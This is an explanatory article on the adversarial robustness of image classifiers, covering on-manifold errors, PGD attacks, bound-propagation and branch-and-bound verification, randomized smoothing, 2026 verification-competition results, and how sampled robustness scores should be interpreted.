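An attack that is not allowed to move along the surface travels almost no further than an unrestricted one, while an attack that is not allowed to leave the surface travels four to six times as far. Most of this difference has a simpler explanation than dimples, which is that nearly all directions in pixel space lead off a surface with so few dimensions. If a classifier's score changed at a steady rate and was equally sensitive in every direction, an attack kept on the surface would have to travel about 7, 4.9 and 6.5 times as far on the three datasets.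 The measured figures are 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. The attack favors directions off the surface more than expected by chance only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The results therefore show that small adversarial changes mostly lead off the surface, but they give little support to the claim that training makes classifiers especially sensitive in those directions.

The learned surface is also only a crude approximation of where real images lie. For MNIST, the test images were an average distance of 2.1 from it, about twice the distance that the unrestricted attack needed to change the label.

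### Errors on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also searched for mistakes along the surface. They changed the numbers that a generator turns into an image, by at most 0.3 each, rather than changing pixels directly. For the real datasets, they trained one generative model per class to approximate the surface. With a single model for all classes, some altered images turned into a different character, so the classifier was right to change its label.

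On-manifold adversarial examples existed for every dataset tested, although they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. One was a handwritten 8 that had lost its tail, and another was a pullover that had lost its collar. Some of the images, especially photographs of faces, looked unrealistic because the learned surfaces are imperfect.

They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training data reduced both the test error and the success of attacks along the surface. The success of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed, except for classifiers that had trained on adversarial examples. For one simple type of network, ordinary attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time whatever the test error. Stutz and colleagues conclude that the mistakes found by searching along the surface are ordinary test errors. If so, proofs about pixel changes provide little information about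 accuracy on new images, and vice versa.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, replaced images with a geometric problem in which the manifold is known exactly. Their data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new random points.

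A search that started from random points on the inner sphere and moved only along the sphere still found errors. The nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A test on 20 million random points had missed these errors, even though they lie on the sphere and close to typical points on it.

The explanation lies in the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Imagine that all of a classifier's errors sit in a cap around the north pole covering 1% of the sphere. In three dimensions the cap begins at height 0.98, so most points are far from it. In 500 dimensions nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator, and a 1% cap begins at a height of only about 0.10. Tadeusz Figiel, Joram Lindenstrauss and Vitali Milman proved in 1977 that a cap is the arrangement that keeps errors farthest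 from typical points, and Gilmer and colleagues derive a limit from their result. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can therefore be no more than roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the dimension and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Even for one error in ten million, this gives about 0.23 in 500 dimensions.

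Errors on the manifold were avoidable with enough data. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, which let them determine exactly whether it made any mistakes. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of the 500 axes. With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, it learned a perfect boundary.

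It is unclear how far this carries over to images. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in 500-dimensional space, whereas estimates of the dimension of image datasets are in the tens. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 10 to 90 dimensions, their search found no errors, although that does not prove there were none. They also showed that no comparable law makes adversarial examples unavoidable on MNIST, by constructing an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies 6.59 from a digit on average. A real network with 0.7% test error had errors only 1.3 away, so it could in principle be much more robust without being more accurate. The sphere experiment does disprove the general claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold, and it shows that a classifier with an excellent test score can still have errors close to most real inputs.

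### How an epsilon-ball sits on the surface

The ball around a sample extends in every direction of pixel space, but the surface of real images extends in only a few. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and an intrinsic dimension of about 12, a random change inside the ball has on average 12/784, or 1.5%, of its squared length along the surface. Nearly all the images in the ball are therefore the sample digit with faint speckle added. A proof over the ball is useful because attacks usually find their examples there, but it covers very few other real digits. Even a small rotation turns some pixels along the edge of a stroke from black to white, which takes the image far outside a ball of radius 0.1.

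Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, define the region that one would ideally check:

$$\mathcal{M}_\epsilon = \{x : \|x - y\| \le \epsilon \text{ for some } y \in \mathcal{M}\}.$$

This is a shell of thickness $\epsilon$ around the whole surface of real images. Balls around samples cover only scattered patches of the shell and leave the surface between those patches unchecked.

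Jin and Rinard roughly estimate how sparse the patches are. The estimate assumes that each CIFAR-10 training image covers a ball of radius 0.25, which is generous because their experiments use a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. Covering a cube with sides of length 1 takes two such balls per dimension, so 16 dimensions would take $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ balls, more than the 50,000 images in the training set. The surface of real images is not a cube and may be much smaller than one, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly the number of balls grows with dimension. In 13 dimensions, the lowest figure for CIFAR-10 in the table of neighbour estimates, covering the cube would take about $4 \times 10^{15}$ balls of radius 8/255.

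The manifold hypothesis therefore justifies ignoring images of static, as long as the classifier's inputs come from a camera or scanner working normally. Those images still matter if an attacker can feed in arbitrary pixel values.

Even if real images fill only a thin part of pixel space, a classifier that is robust at the samples may not be robust at the real images between them. For problems with two well-separated classes, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a network can be robust at all $N$ training points with a number of weights roughly proportional to $N \times D$. They also prove that being robust at nearly all unseen points can require a network whose size grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. This is a worst-case result, and real images may be easier. But they point to the same gap in practice, where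 some training methods make classifiers robust at nearly 100% of CIFAR-10 training images but leave a large robust error on new ones. A clean result around images that the classifier trained on is therefore weak evidence that it is robust at other real images.

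## How is the region around one image checked?

Checking a classifier around a thousand samples means repeating the same task for each one, using either an attack or a verifier. A third method, randomized smoothing, replaces the classifier with a noisy version of itself and uses statistics to infer how that version behaves near the sample. A network small enough to work out by hand shows what each method can and cannot determine.

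### A network with two pixels

The network takes an "image" of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has two ReLUs:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 + 1.$$

The margin $m$ is the score of the correct label minus the score of the only other label, so the classifier is right when $m$ is positive. To keep the arithmetic simple, the pixels may take any value, including negative ones.

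At the sample image $(1, 0)$, both ReLUs output 1 and the margin $m$ is 1. The classifier is robust there at radius $\epsilon$ if $m$ is positive for every $x_1$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ and every $x_2$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

### Searching with gradients

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Aleksander Madry and his co-authors popularised in 2017. At each step it computes the gradient, a list that gives, for each pixel, how fast the margin changes when that pixel changes. It then moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the margin, and pulls any pixel that has left the ball back to the edge:

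$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x^{(t)} - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla m\bigl(x^{(t)}\bigr)\right).$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ stands for the pulling back. Many versions raise the training loss instead of lowering the margin, for the same purpose.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.6$ and $\eta = 0.2$, and the search starts at $(1,0)$. Both ReLUs pass their inputs through, so the margin is $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)+1 = 1 + 2x_2$. The margin depends only on the second pixel, which PGD lowers. PGD moves to $(1,-0.2)$, $(1,-0.4)$ and $(1,-0.6)$, where the margins are 0.6, 0.2 and $-0.2$, so the last point is an adversarial example.

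With $\epsilon = 0.3$ the same search stops at $(1,-0.3)$ with a margin of 0.4. This is the lowest margin in the ball, but the run doesn't establish that.

A search can miss a failure around a different sample, centred at $(-0.3, 0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.7$. Both ReLUs receive $-0.3$ and output 0, so the margin is 1 and small changes to either pixel don't affect it. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD started from the centre never moves. Yet $(0.4, -0.7)$ lies inside the ball and has a margin of $-0.1$. Starting from random points in the ball helps, but only about 31% of them lead to the failure. The rest end up where the gradient is zero, so five random starts would all miss the failure about one time in six.

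Large networks can have the same defect. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 leaves every label the same, but the computed confidence often rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the usual loss to 0. The classifier then looks robust to a simple attack. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on gradients that were unhelpful to an attacker. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

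Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and the other using a loss that does not change when the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it can still work where the loss is flat. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for all but one it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

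SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered in the 2026 verification competition, runs PGD first and then a quick attempt at proof. On the competition's CIFAR-100 problems it found 33 violations, as many as any other tool, and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it found 35, while the best tool found 39. But on SoundnessBench, a set of artificial problems with counterexamples hidden on purpose, SuperSimple found none, while the best tool found 45. So when a PGD search finds no violation, that is decent evidence that an ordinary network has none in the region searched, but it can't rule one out.

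### Proof by interval bounds

A verifier has to cover all the images in the ball at once. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, replaces each number in the network with a range that is sure to contain it and passes the ranges through the layers.

At $(1,0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the pixels lie in $[0.8, 1.2]$ and $[-0.2, 0.2]$. Their sum and their difference both lie in $[0.6, 1.4]$, and so do $h_1$ and $h_2$. The margin is lowest when $h_1$ is as small and $h_2$ as large as possible:

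$$m \ge 0.6 - 1.4 + 1 = 0.2.$$

This value is positive, so the classifier is robust throughout the ball. The proof covers infinitely many images and takes little more computation than running the network twice.

At $\epsilon = 0.3$ the ranges widen to $[0.4, 1.6]$, and the same calculation gives $0.4 - 1.6 + 1 = -0.2$. The verifier must return "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.4. The bound is too low because $h_1 = 0.4$ requires $x_1 = 0.7$ and $h_2 = 1.6$ requires $x_1 = 1.3$, and no image has both. Intervals record the range of each unit but not that the two units share their inputs. In this example they prove robustness only for radii below 0.25, half the true limit of 0.5.

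The loss grows from layer to layer, so intervals rarely prove anything useful about a deep network with ordinary training. Some developers therefore use the bounds during training, computing the worst margin the intervals allow and adjusting the weights to raise it. This is called certified training, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

### Proof by linear bounds

Linear bound propagation accounts for the inputs that units share. It replaces each unit's range with two linear functions of the pixels, one that never exceeds the unit's value and one that never falls below it.

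At $\epsilon = 0.3$ this takes no approximation, because both ReLUs have positive inputs everywhere in the ball. The verifier substitutes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ into the margin. The terms in $x_1$ cancel, which is precisely what the intervals missed, and leave

$$m = 1 + 2x_2 \ge 1 - 0.6 = 0.4.$$

A ReLU whose input can be negative or positive inside the ball is called unstable, and its output follows a bent line. Suppose its input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$. The bent line lies below the straight line joining its two ends, and above any line through the origin with slope $a$ between 0 and 1:

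$$a\,z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

The verifier uses whichever side makes the margin smaller and works backwards through the layers until only pixels remain. It then sets each pixel to the end of its range that lowers the result. The table below gives the outcome for the sample $(1,0)$ at three radii, with the best slope.

| $\epsilon$ | Lower limit from intervals | Lower limit from linear bounds | True lowest margin | What follows |
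|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Both methods prove robustness |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Only linear bounds prove robustness |
| 0.6 | −1.2 | −0.28 | −0.2 | The point $(1, -0.6)$ is a counterexample |

Neither method can prove the property at 0.6, because it is false there. But a negative lower limit does not prove a violation, so the verifier still has to search for a point that violates the property.

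### Branch and bound

Sometimes the property holds and the best straight lines still fail to prove it. Keep the same network, but put the sample at $(0.48, 0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.48$. The input of each ReLU now ranges from $-0.48$ to 1.44, so both are unstable. The upper line for $h_2$ has slope $1.44/1.92 = 0.75$, and the bound becomes

$$m \;\ge\; a\,(x_1 + x_2) \;-\; 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2) \;+\; 0.64.$$

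The lower limit is $-0.44$ for a slope of $a = 0$ and $-0.20$ for $a = 1$. The highest lower limit that any slope gives is $-0.08$, at $a = 0.75$, while the true minimum is 0.04.

Branch and bound splits the problem according to the state of one unstable ReLU and bounds each part separately. Splitting on $h_2$ gives two cases:

- If $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, then $h_2 = 0$. Since $h_1$ is never negative, the margin is at least 1.
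- If $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, then $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ exactly. Since $h_1$ is always at least $x_1 + x_2$, the margin is at least $1 + 2x_2$, which is at least 0.04.

Every image in the ball falls into one of the two cases, so one split completes the proof. Splitting on $h_1$ with the same line for $h_2$ would have left $-0.08$ in both cases, and the verifier would have needed another split. Verifiers therefore put a lot of effort into choosing which unit to split next.

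Given enough time, branch and bound finds either a proof or a counterexample, because the network is linear in each case once the state of every unstable ReLU is fixed. The number of cases can double with each unstable unit. The method is practical on networks with thousands of units only because the bounds prove most cases after a few splits.

The Relusplitter benchmark makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network to have more unstable units while computing exactly the same function. According to Ladner and colleagues, the two leading verifiers solved all 120 of its problems in 2026, but SuperSimple, which does not split, solved 52.

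Giving the verifier more time tends to help little. Le and Cao set a limit of five minutes per image because α,β-CROWN needed no more than that for nearly all the problems it solved in the 2025 competition. A small increase in the radius can make a much bigger difference. For their MNIST networks, which were trained in the ordinary way, the average number of images proved robust out of 100 fell from 81.6 at $\epsilon = 0.006$ to 22.3 at $\epsilon = 0.008$.

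### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses only the classifier's labels, whereas bound propagation requires access to the network's internals and takes more computation as the network grows. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave randomized smoothing its best-known form in 2019. They turn a classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often to copies of the image with random noise added. The noise is independent for each pixel and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.

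Suppose that $f$ gives the winning label to noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Then $g$ gives that label to every image within Euclidean distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. To see why, imagine moving the centre of the noise away from $x$. Among all classifiers with the same $p$, the one that loses its majority soonest is one whose boundary is flat and lies straight ahead. That boundary is exactly $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away, so no other classifier can switch earlier.

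In the example network, the boundary near $(1,0)$ is the flat line $x_2 = -0.5$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, about 97.75% of noisy copies get the right label, which gives a radius of 0.50.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a real network, so the method estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower limit. If 22 out of 1,000 noisy copies of $(1,0)$ got the wrong label, one could claim a radius of 0.44 with 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 copies and the same error rate, the radius would rise to just under 0.50. There is a 0.1% chance that an unlucky sample makes the claimed radius too large, so the guarantee is statistical, unlike a verifier's proof.

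Sampling also makes the method slow. Cohen and his co-authors used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics processor. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on $p$ is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed $3.8\sigma$. Reaching $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies. A larger $\sigma$ extends the radius with less computation, but the classifier then has to recognise noisier pictures and makes more mistakes.

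On ImageNet, Cohen and his co-authors certified that their classifier stays correct within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and others raised this to 71% by placing an existing image denoiser in front of a large, standard classifier. No bound-propagation method works on networks nearly that large at a comparable radius.

Two differences make these figures hard to compare with a verifier's. The guarantee applies to $g$, which must run $f$ many times for each prediction, and not to $f$ alone. The region is also a round ball instead of a cube. A corner of the L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$ lies at a Euclidean distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{D}$ from the centre, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 pixel values, the largest cube that fits inside a ball of Euclidean radius 0.5 has $\epsilon = 0.0013$, about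 a third of one grey level. The round ball allows larger changes, though, if they affect only a few pixels.

### The verifiers in 2026

Each problem in the annual competition concerns a fixed network, so the contest is between verifiers and attacks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools. The field grew to thirteen in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won again. It runs linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool tunes for each problem, and the β refers to a way of including the split conditions in the bounds.

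Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second with 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it in two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. PyRAT came third. It tracks sets called zonotopes, which, like linear bounds, record how units depend on shared inputs. NeuralSAT came fourth. It borrows a method from programs that solve logic puzzles. When it rules out a combination of ReLU states, it records the combination and skips other cases that contain it.

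A few of the "verified" results are not proofs. SobolBox samples the region and refines the extreme values it finds, and its creator describes its positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, includes a statistical method for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. The score tables do not distinguish these results from proofs.

The table shows how the four leading tools did on the image classifier benchmarks. Each pair gives the number of properties proved and the number of violations found.

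| Networks | Questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNets for CIFAR-100, 2.5 to 3.8 million weights | 200 | 127 / 33 | 125 / 33 | 88 / 31 | 104 / 33 |
| One ResNet for TinyImageNet, 3.6 million weights | 200 | 139 / 38 | 139 / 39 | 75 / 35 | 100 / 36 |
| Six convolutional networks with certified training | 60 | 27 / 11 | 22 / 11 | 6 / 10 | 16 / 4 |
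| Nine fully connected networks for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 180 | 25 / 127 | 25 / 127 | 24 / 126 | 24 / 127 |
| Two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 / 0 | 111 / 0 | 70 / 0 | 63 / 0 |
| VGG16 for ImageNet, 138 million weights | 18 | 18 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 15 / 0 |
| Three binary networks for traffic signs | 45 | 0 / 36 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The people who proposed several of the benchmarks first removed the easy images, so these shares don't describe ordinary test images. The tools have improved on older problems. Three of them, including the winner, solved all 186 problems about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed about 110 hours to prove a single rule for 41 of those networks.

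The results are poorest for the traffic-sign networks, whose weights and signals are mostly limited to $+1$ and $-1$. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and the other nine remain unresolved.

ACT's result on vision transformers should be treated with caution. The tool came tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. On the CIFAR-100 ResNets, it reported 35 proofs to the winner's 127. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the difference. The creators of the vision-transformer benchmark had already removed most images for which a strong attack finds a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks.

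The organisers can only catch a false proof if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In the main track, they recorded no wrong answers for Vibecheck or PyRAT and one for α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT had 94, but that count combines wrong verdicts with missing counterexamples, so it does not show how many were false proofs.

### How these networks compare with ordinary classifiers

The two vision transformers have two and three layers, three attention heads per layer, and between 68,000 and 76,000 weights. A standard "Base" vision transformer has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 86 million weights, over a thousand times as many. The small ones label about 60% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the best ordinary classifiers exceed 99%. The radius is $1/255$, so each pixel value can change by at most one grey level. Even so, the winner failed to answer 77 of the 200 questions within the limit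 of 100 seconds each.

The larger CIFAR-100 network is closer to normal practice because its design is almost the same as that of ResNet-18, a common small classifier. However, its developers used linear bounds during training, which ordinary developers do not do.

VGG16 is a full-size ImageNet classifier from 2014, and its 138 million weights make it by far the largest network in the table. The 18 questions about it allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. Changing one pixel leaves nearly all of the input fixed, so far fewer ReLUs are likely to be unstable than in a full ball. The successes on VGG16 show that verifiers can load and bound a network of that size, but not that they can prove robustness to visible changes across a whole photograph.

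The six networks with certified training are less accurate because they are trained so that their robustness can be proved. At $\epsilon = 2/255$, the two CIFAR-10 networks label 83.5% and 85.4% of test images correctly. At $8/255$, accuracy drops to between 57% and 58%. For TinyImageNet at $1/255$, it is about 41%.

Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed this benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 hit the limit. At $2/255$, the verifier proved 66.0% of images robust for the narrower network and ran out of time on 6.6%. For the wider network, it proved 60.3% robust and ran out of time on 14.3%. If all the unfinished images were robust, the wider network would be robust on more images than the narrower one, 74.6% to 72.6%, so the proofs alone don't show which network is more robust.

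### Rounding errors and counterexamples

A counterexample can be ambiguous when its true margin is close to zero, because a rounding error can determine which label a computer reports. In the example network, the lowest margin at $(1,0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.5$ is exactly 0.

The 2026 competition rules allow a small error in a counterexample's scores but none in its position. The organisers run the network on the image in one fixed software environment. If the computed scores break the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof receives a penalty. If the scores break it only after the organisers allow an error of up to $10^{-4}$, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised.

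Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise. Their reference run also rounds its numbers, while many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, so the rules make borderline verdicts repeatable but don't guarantee that they hold on every machine. Le and Cao add that, in the 2025 competition, rounding could make the same verification give different answers on different hardware.

Some verifiers include rounding errors in their bounds. PyRAT's developers say that it does so on a CPU, but they don't claim this for the GPU it uses for large networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as a program and includes rounding in the specification. It provides 912 test problems in C, with networks of up to 170,000 weights, and evaluates eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. These networks are far smaller than the ResNets in the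 competition. Le and Cao cite a benchmark of this kind on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong.

Others can check a counterexample by running the image through the classifier, but the organisers currently have no similar way to check a claim of proof. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goals include requiring verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

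## How are samples drawn from real data, and what does the score mean?

Checking one epsilon-ball tests a classifier only around one image. To evaluate the whole classifier, researchers repeat the check around many real images and report the share that pass. They use that share to estimate how often the classifier would pass around images they did not check. The quality of the estimate depends on how many images they check and how they choose them.

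### The usual procedure

The images come from a held-out test set, because a network can be robust around its training images without being robust around new ones. The tester takes some or all of the test images and drops those the classifier mislabels. A verifier or an attack then checks the ball of the same fixed radius $\epsilon$ around each remaining image, and the tester reports the share that pass.

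The share of images at which a network is robust can be taken out of all the sampled images or only those it labels correctly. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen checked a small MNIST network on the first 100 test images at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The network labelled 88 correctly and was robust at 69 of those. They report a certification rate of 69 out of 88, or 78%. Certified accuracy counts mislabelled images as failures, which gives 69%. On the same images, a network that labelled only ten correctly and was robust at nine of them would have a certification rate of 90% and a certified accuracy of 9%.

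Both numbers also depend heavily on the radius, as the steep drop in the scores of Le and Cao's MNIST networks showed, so a score means very little without its radius.

### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Let $n$ be the number of sample images, including the mislabelled ones. The two usual scores are

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\text{images labelled correctly on which the attack fails}}{n},$$

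$$\text{certified accuracy} = \frac{\text{images labelled correctly and proved robust}}{n}.$$

Robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true share of robust images in the sample, because a better attack might break some of the images that survived. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a verifier can fail to prove that a robust image is robust. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes both bounds. The upper bound is more reliable, because the lower bound holds only if the verifier is sound.

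The gap between the bounds can be wide. For the MNIST network above, a faster incomplete method proves only 56 images robust, while the complete verifier finds 69. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen prefer complete verifiers for comparing networks, because an incomplete one can give a higher score to a network that is easier to verify but no more robust.

Time limits leave a gap between the lower and upper bounds even for a complete verifier. They left the ranking unresolved for the two CIFAR-10 networks at $2/255$ and for the two TinyImageNet networks with certified training. On all 10,000 TinyImageNet test images, Ladner and colleagues' results put the true share between 27.81% and 30.17% for the narrower network and between 28.35% and 32.36% for the wider one.

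### From the sample to other images

Both bounds describe the sample. Generalising to other images takes some statistics. Let $p$ be the share of all images from the same source that the classifier labels correctly and robustly. If the tester draws $n$ images independently, the chance that all of them pass is $p^n$. The 95% lower confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is exactly 5%:

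$$p_L^{\,n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_L = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 100$ this gives $p_L = 0.9705$. A tester who proves robustness around all 100 randomly drawn images can claim, with 95% confidence, that the true share is at least about 97.0%. If the tester had first dropped the mislabelled images and then checked 100 others, the 97.0% would apply only to images that the network labels correctly. If the tester had only run an attack that failed on all 100 images, without proving robustness, the 97.0% would be a lower bound on the share of images that withstand that attack.

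The remaining 3% is a limit on failures, and for larger samples it shrinks roughly as $3/n$. A failure here means that the network mislabels the image or that an adversarial example exists somewhere in its ball, even if no camera would ever produce it. All 10,000 MNIST test images passing would support a failure rate below about 0.03%. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

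images without a single failure.

Scores in the middle of the range are less precise. A certified accuracy of 69 out of 100 images has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. With 10,000 images, the margin is about one point.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objects to the whole practice of checking robustness around sample images, and names the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, as an example. Any classifier that uses more than one label must have points where it is not robust. If a random sample contains none of them, the tester would be wrong to conclude that the network is robust. The objection is right about this, and a "certified" network has been shown to be robust only around the images that somebody checked. But the objection doesn't rule out estimating the share of images around which the network is robust, because the argument about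 blending a 3 into an 8 proves that failures exist without showing how common they are.

### Which images the estimate covers

The calculation assumes that the sample images are drawn independently from the same distribution as the images the classifier will receive in use. Test sets satisfy this assumption only loosely.

The order of the images in a file can matter. Le and Cao, like Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, use the first 100 images of the MNIST test set. MNIST's creators warned that the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so the first 100 are not a random sample of the set.

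The score also depends on the mix of classes in the sample. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen ran the small MNIST network on the first 100 test images of each of four digits, at $\epsilon = 0.05$. It was correct and robust on 95 of the 0s and 98 of the 1s, but on only 78 each of the 2s and 3s. A post office that sees many 2s would need a different average from one that sees many 1s, which is why some safety assessments weight results by the conditions of use.

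A larger change in the source of the images can lower even plain accuracy. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark includes a network trained on German signs. It correctly labels 96.45% of German test images, but only 88.17% of Belgian images and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though its developers kept only the classes the foreign datasets share with the German one. A robustness score from German images would not necessarily apply to Belgian ones.

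A score may also contain few independent draws. For each of that benchmark's three networks, the developers picked three random test images and checked each at five radii, which makes 15 questions but only three draws. Even if a verifier had proved all 15, the lower confidence bound at any one radius would be only $0.05^{1/3}$, or 37%. Successive frames from one video cause the same problem because they show nearly the same scene.

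### Benchmarks that leave out easy images

Competition organisers want to know which verifier is best, and questions that every tool can answer do not help them. Many benchmark designers therefore remove these questions, so the pass rates cannot be used to describe the networks.

For the vision-transformer benchmark, the designers removed every CIFAR-10 test image for which an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example, and every image that a quick linear-bound method could prove robust. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, they removed the images that were easy to prove robust but kept some images with adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch verifiers that wrongly report images as proven robust. The TinyImageNet benchmark used a similar filter.

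To illustrate the effect, suppose two networks each label all 1,000 test images correctly, and the designers filter the images as they did for the vision transformers.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed because a quick method proves them robust | 700 | 100 |
| Removed because an attack breaks them | 100 | 700 |
| Left in the benchmark | 200 | 200 |
| Proved by the verifier under test | 120 | 120 |
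| Pass rate on the benchmark | 60% | 60% |
| Certified accuracy on all 1,000 images | 82% | 22% |

For the benchmark of networks with certified training, Konstantin Kaulen sorted images by difficulty, using the running times from his check of the full test set. For each network, he drew two images that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that hit the 1,000-second limit. Images that hit the limit make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the full test set, so his results on the full set are a better measure of how robust these networks are.

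### Images chosen because they are likely to fail

Some methods choose the images where a failure is most likely. Feng, Chen and colleagues (*Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel*, 2018) look for images whose two highest class scores are close. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously with the input, so a small change to the image is more likely to reverse a small lead than a large one. The MNIST images with the smallest leads were unclear and hard even for people to recognise.

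The method computes the lead on 1,000 random inputs and uses the smallest value as a threshold. It then samples inputs until it finds one with a lead below the threshold, raising the threshold by 10% if this takes too long. Next, it runs a quick search that changes one input value at a time and keeps any change that shrinks the lead. If the search finds no adversarial example, the method runs the verifier Reluplex.

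They tested the choice of centres, without the quick search, on three MNIST networks at three radii, with 24 hours of computing for each combination. Averaged over three repeats, Reluplex completed about 40 checks in total around randomly chosen centres and found one counterexample. Around centres with a small lead, it completed 511 and found 463. Fewer checks finished around random centres partly because Reluplex usually takes much longer to prove robustness than to find a violation, so that result rests on little data. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where many more checks around random centres finished, the average rate of counterexamples was 24% for these and 92% for centres with a small lead.

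Choosing the centres also raised the success rate of four attacks on MNIST networks, by 3.2 times on average. The gain was largest for weak attacks. A weak setting of one simple gradient attack succeeded on 7% of random images and 59% of chosen ones, while a much stronger setting succeeded on 92% and 93%.

This approach is useful for finding examples to repair a network, but its failure rates do not apply to ordinary images. To estimate an overall rate, the tester also needs to know how common the chosen kind of image is. If 5% of images had a small lead and 90% of those failed, while 1% of the others failed, the overall rate would be $0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.01$, or about 5.5%.

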